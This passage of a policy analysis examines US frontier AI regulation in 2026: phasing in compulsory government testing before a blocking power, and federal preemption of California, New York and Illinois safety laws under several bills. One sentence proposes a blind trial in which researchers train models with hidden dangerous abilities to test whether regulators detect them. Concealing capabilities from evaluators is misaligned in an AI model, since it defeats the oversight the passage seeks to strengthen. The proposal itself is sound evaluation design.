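Another compromise is to begin with compulsory testing and add a veto once officials can use it well. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said his big concern was locking society into a bad arrangement. An early veto could do that if officials built a large approval system around tests that soon became useless. Delay could do it too, because companies that grew rich without a veto would have more money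 to oppose one.

Waiting to create a veto makes most sense for prior approval, which requires officials to judge every model, including those whose risks are uncertain. It makes less sense for emergency orders based on a demonstrated danger. If CAISI found next month that Petrel could shut down hospitals, a veto that the government would only consider in three years would come too late to protect them.

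A disaster could force the second step, as disasters did in American drug law in 1938 and 1962. But serious warnings don't always lead to stricter rules. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 increased pressure for regulation, but in September the White House accepted voluntary commitments from AI companies instead of new federal rules, Claims Journal reported. The polls suggest that most voters would accept a stronger rule but few would punish a legislator for failing to pass one.

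Congress could avoid depending on a later vote by putting both steps in the first law. For example, compulsory testing might start in 2027 and a blocking power on 1 January 2029, unless Congress voted to postpone the blocking power. That power could begin sooner if CAISI met published conditions, such as finishing its tests on time for a year and detecting most of the dangerous models in a blind trial. Researchers could prepare the trial by training some models to have hidden dangerous abilities. A fixed date would matter because a condition alone might never be met. The FRONTIER Act has that weakness, since its duty to hire a licensed auditor begins only after a qualified auditor exists.

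The first stage could also provide evidence on whether the second is necessary. CAISI could publish how many models companies released against its advice and what happened in each case. If companies nearly always fixed serious problems, the case for a veto would be weaker. If a company released a model after CAISI had warned of a catastrophic danger, the law could bring the veto into force immediately, in time to block the next model and perhaps to recall the one already released.

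## How does compulsory testing enter the dispute over state AI laws?

A federal testing law would also have to settle what happens to the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Many Republicans and some AI companies want Congress to override state laws, and the more recent proposals offer federal oversight in return. A bill could end the state rules the day it became law, but a federal testing programme would take years to build. Under the two House proposals by Obernolte and Trahan, states would give up binding rules for a system in which government testing remained voluntary.

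### Floor, ceiling, field and freeze

The Constitution's supremacy clause lets Congress displace state law, in whole or in part. If Congress required an audit of each frontier developer every two years, it could also decide whether to displace Illinois's law, which will require one every year from 2028.

| What Congress enacts | Illinois's annual audit | What Illinois could still do |
|---|---|---|
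| A federal floor | Stays in force | Add stricter rules |
| A federal ceiling | Illinois may enforce an audit every two years but not the extra one | Match the federal rule |
| Exclusion of states from the field | Illinois may not enforce any audit duty, even one identical to the federal rule | Regulate other subjects |
| A temporary freeze | Illinois may not enforce it until the freeze ends | Prepare rules for later |

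The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as an example of a floor because it sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The Center also points out that a freeze, usually called a moratorium, doesn't require Congress to replace the state laws it suspends with a federal standard.

Congress can combine these forms in one bill, for example by excluding states from a field for three years. The size of the field often matters more than the form, because a ban on state regulation of AI development would displace many laws, compared with very few for a ban on state audits of frontier developers.

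### From a moratorium to a bargain

Supporters of preemption first sought it without offering much in return. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have replaced nearly all AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing".

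That autumn, supporters tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In a November letter, House Democrats objected that the federal government had not yet enacted any comprehensive AI safety or accountability law, and that it was irresponsible to stop the states without meaningful federal protections in place (Rep. Matsui's office, *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*, 2025). This second attempt also failed.

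In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). He then acted without Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so his order of 11 December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to recommend legislation.

The task force got its first result in April 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block Colorado's AI Act. According to Jung, the Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that, and Colorado later replaced the law with a narrower one. Colorado gave way so quickly that the case doesn't show much about how a state would do if it fought. The result is also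 weak evidence about California's SB 53, because Colorado's law dealt with algorithmic bias.

Congress has not passed the single standard that Trump wanted. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presented Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act as a response to the White House's call for one. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Bullock reports that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities persuaded Trahan to join him. He accepted substantial federal duties for AI companies in exchange for her agreement to broad preemption.

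Testing was part of the justification for this bargain. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's stated reason for preemption was to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". But the draft's model-testing programme was voluntary, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. In return, the states would mainly have received a system of licensed private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, added an emergency power to stop a model but no duty to submit one for government testing. OpenAI's blueprint is the proposal that includes compulsory government testing in what it offers in return for displacing state law.

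### What each proposal would take from the states

| Proposal | What states would lose | When | Federal testing and audits in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Power to regulate "the same frontier safety risks" | Once the federal framework is in place | Compulsory CAISI tests without a veto, once CAISI is ready |
| Anthropic's framework | Only the functions that Congress expressly takes over | After Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Compulsory outside evaluation |
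| Great American AI Act | Power to regulate AI development specifically | For three years from enactment | Voluntary government tests and compulsory private audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Power to impose new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | From enactment, with no end date | Compulsory private audits |
| Trahan's November revision | Power to go below a federal floor | Depends on the final text | Private audits |

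OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would replace state AI laws with a federal law modelled on them, but leave states in control of subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds that until Congress acts, states can create a national standard themselves by passing matching laws. Lehane warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources from safety. But if states can match each other's laws without Congress, uniformity alone is a weaker reason for Congress to step in.

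The scope of the preemption OpenAI proposes is also unclear. Khan, in the markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, expects years of litigation over the meaning of "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress defines the phrase precisely. A state law on AI hacking tools, for example, could be described as either a frontier-safety law or ordinary consumer protection.

Anthropic sets a stricter condition, opposing any preemption unless Congress enacts a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Courts would have to resolve doubts in favour of the states. Read literally, the condition might rule out preemption by any federal law that lacks a power to block models, since that is the strongest measure Anthropic describes. But because the framework makes that power optional, a lawmaker could argue that compulsory evaluation with fines was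 enough. On that reading, the condition would protect the states much less.

The Great American AI Act had the broadest preemption of the current proposals. MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026) quotes the draft's ban on any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft exempted laws of general application, common-law remedies and rules on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

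Bullock doubts that courts would keep the ban narrow. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to decide whether to look at a state law's wording or its practical effect. He expects them to look at the effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had instead banned the sale of certain meat. The court rejected the sales ban because, in practice, it regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Courts might likewise reject a state rule for chatbot operators if they could comply only by changing how a model was trained.

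On that reading, the draft would have displaced much more than three frontier-safety laws. Bullock's list of laws that it would almost certainly preempt includes a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement law, and California's AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data. The draft might also preempt some state chatbot laws that protect children. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office confirmed the draft would preempt AB 2013.

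For the frontier-safety laws, the sponsors used "federalize", a softer word than "preempt". The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would federalize. Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalizing and preempting a law. The term may have caused some confusion, since the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

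*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would preempt state law much more narrowly. Section 9 covers only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, audits or evaluations by outsiders, and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes auditing of frontier AI, praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

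However, section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and it does not define "new". If the word means "adopted after this law", SB 53 survives. If it means "additional to federal duties", California could keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that match federal law, but states could not require more than federal law does. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors probably wanted neither result. Congress could settle the question by naming the laws it meant to displace.

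State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcing the FRONTIER Act, though states could not change its rules. They could choose to receive auditors' reports and could sue for penalties. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended.

On 19 November Trahan revised her plan so that the federal rules would be a floor. Illinois could then keep its annual audit even if Congress required fewer audits or less demanding ones. This largely meets the states' objections but gives up most of what supporters of preemption wanted. Senator Cruz wants any bill to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and a floor would leave the stricter ones in place. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, and its effect on the states will be unclear until there is a full text, because preemption depends so much on exact wording.

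### When state law ends before federal testing begins

Khan's main warning about OpenAI's blueprint is that preemption could come first, removing state laws before a working federal system exists to replace them. Congress can displace state law with one sentence, but CAISI would need tested methods, expert staff, classified computers and certified assessors before the federal system worked.

OpenAI partly avoids this by asking for preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But "in place" could mean once Congress passes the framework or once CAISI tests its first model, and those dates could be years apart.

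The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. ARI objects that the Act's preemption would begin immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to set up. The table adds state law to the earlier example, in which the bill becomes law on 1 March 2027 and the first auditor gets its licence nine months later.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States lose their power over the three subjects, and the Secretary of Commerce gains the emergency power |
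| 28 August 2027 | Federal rules for safety frameworks and auditors' licences are due |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have published frameworks that meet federal requirements |
| 1 December 2028 | Very large developers must have hired a licensed auditor |

If courts read section 9 as the sponsors intend, then for a year no government could require a safety framework. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but California could no longer fine them under SB 53 for ignoring them. The Secretary could stop a dangerous model during that year, but would have less information for deciding which one to stop.

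California could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as those it is using to sue OpenAI, because section 9 does not affect them. But these laws are better suited to punishing harm after it happens than to getting regular reports.

The federal dates could easily slip. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office that would implement it. The fees in the July text cover running the register of developers, but not the harder work of writing standards and licensing auditors.

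A court could also strike down the federal duties while leaving the preemption in force. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive court review. For example, an AI company could challenge compulsory disclosure on free-speech grounds. If it won, the federal reports would end, and states might still be unable to require their own.

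### Ways to close the gap

The simplest fix is to delay preemption. If state law stayed in force until 1 March 2028 in the example above, developers would move straight from state frameworks to federal ones. They would save no compliance costs in the first year, but the burden would be small because, as Bullock finds, the June draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. A fixed date works badly only if the federal programme is late, since Congress would then have to pass an extension or accept the gap.

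Congress could instead end each state duty when its federal replacement began. State framework duties would end in March 2028, and state audit duties would continue for each developer until a licensed auditor had finished its first report on that developer. This would be harder to draft, but developers would still be audited if the licensing of auditors were delayed.

Preemption could also begin when CAISI was ready, which would suit OpenAI's plan. But if the Secretary of Commerce decided when that was, they could declare CAISI ready too early because they disliked state AI laws, or might never do so because they disliked federal testing. The law could instead use facts that are easier to check, such as whether CAISI had tested every covered model on time for six months, and have the Government Accountability Office confirm them.

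A sunset, or expiry date, forces Congress to reconsider an arrangement that may be out of date, but it doesn't shorten any initial gap in oversight. The Great American AI Act's preemption would have ended after three years, along with its federal transparency and audit duties. If audits had taken 18 months to begin, they would have lasted only another 18 months unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act has no sunset, and ARI objects that it would restrict the states permanently.

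Bullock thinks this loss of future laws matters more than the loss of current ones. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he expects them to want stronger ones as models become more dangerous. If Congress displaced state laws and then failed to update its own, the rules of 2026 could last indefinitely. A sunset clause would help. To address the risk in the courts, Congress could add a clause restoring the states' powers over a subject if a judge struck down the federal duties on it.

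### Does a visibility requirement justify as much preemption as a veto?

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave Roll Call a useful principle: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." Under this principle, a federal visibility requirement could justify replacing state disclosure, audit and reporting duties once it was working. Bullock calls this one-to-one exchange very reasonable. He adds that the federal version could be better because federal agencies have far more experience than Illinois in writing and enforcing complex technical rules.

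The same requirement would not justify taking away a state's power to restrict a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could warn that Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, was unsafe, and the developer could still release it. If federal preemption also stopped California from acting on that warning, no government would have a power designed to keep Petrel off the market.

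A federal veto makes a stronger case for excluding state vetoes, because each additional veto raises the chance that a safe model is blocked. If ten large states each tested a safe model, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65 percent. If the company could not easily offer the model in some states and not others, one mistake could keep it from the whole country. If the states could only issue warnings, ten mistaken ones would be a nuisance, but customers could compare them and the model would stay on sale.

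Even a strong federal veto would be a poor reason to end state disclosure, because officials with a veto need information and state reports could supply some of it. A federal law could therefore leave the release decision to the federal government alone but set only a minimum for disclosure, which states could exceed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite. It displaces state disclosure and audit duties, but its exclusive procedure for imminent risks binds only federal officials.

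### Could a state test or block a model itself?

No federal statute now prevents a state from requiring tests of frontier models, so a legislature could go further than the three existing laws. It is harder to say whether a state could run the tests well and whether the courts would allow the requirement.

Lehane argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems. His argument is persuasive for biological and nuclear weapons, because a state cannot easily get the secret information needed to judge a model's answers. But to test for hacking skills, a state could hire an outside evaluator, as developers do. Bullock also sees constitutional limits on a state agency that tries to regulate software companies based elsewhere.

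A state veto would also work poorly if it applied only within the state. If California barred Petrel, the developer could still sell it everywhere else, and a criminal in Nevada could use it to attack a hospital in Los Angeles. California could try to stop a company based there from releasing Petrel anywhere, but that would let one state decide for the whole country, and the company would probably challenge the order as interference with interstate commerce.

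The FRONTIER Act would block most state testing. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new requirements that developers provide access to their models for outside evaluation or get approval before release. The bill gives federal testers no such access either, so no government in the United States could then compel a developer to submit a model for a government test before release.

The July text may leave room for a direct state ban. Suppose California made it illegal to release a model if the developer's own tests had found that it could shut down hospitals. That law would require no disclosure, outside audit or incident report, so it might fall outside section 9's three subjects. A developer would argue that the law conflicted with the Secretary's power to decide such cases, and a court might agree. Even if the ban survived, California could not test models to find out which ones were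 dangerous.

It would be safer for states to require testing as customers. California could refuse to buy any model that had not passed an independent test, much as OpenAI wants federal agencies to avoid unevaluated models. But a company that cared little about state contracts could ignore the rule.

### Who opposes preemption, and why

Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports objections from Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and from the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. The Examiner also noted that activists on both the left and the right wanted far-reaching state rules.

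The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. It argued that the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment", a criticism that Bullock considers somewhat misguided because no other federal proposal had gone as far. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union also opposed the draft, calling it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

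Industry also had reservations about the bargain. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained by contrast that the new duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. That objection is strongest if the state laws are no longer in force.

Supporters reply that AI risks cross state borders. An article in Lawfare argues that the federal government should be responsible for how companies develop AI, and the states for many questions about its use, such as when teachers may use it. This division is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, since the decision affects everyone. It is less convincing for incident reports, which several governments can receive without interfering with each other.

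When they released the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". That is a good argument for a national minimum, but it doesn't show that states should be barred from offering their residents more protection. The case for barring them has to rest on the cost of complying with different rules. For frontier safety that cost is still modest, because the three state laws are similar and only a few large companies have to meet their main requirements. It would rise if more states passed laws that conflicted or required separate tests.

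Trahan's floor may appeal to the Democrats who will control the House in January. But it would not create the single standard Trump has demanded, and he could veto the bill. He and Cruz might accept a floor for disclosure if Congress also barred states from requiring their own tests or blocking models, but neither has offered that trade.
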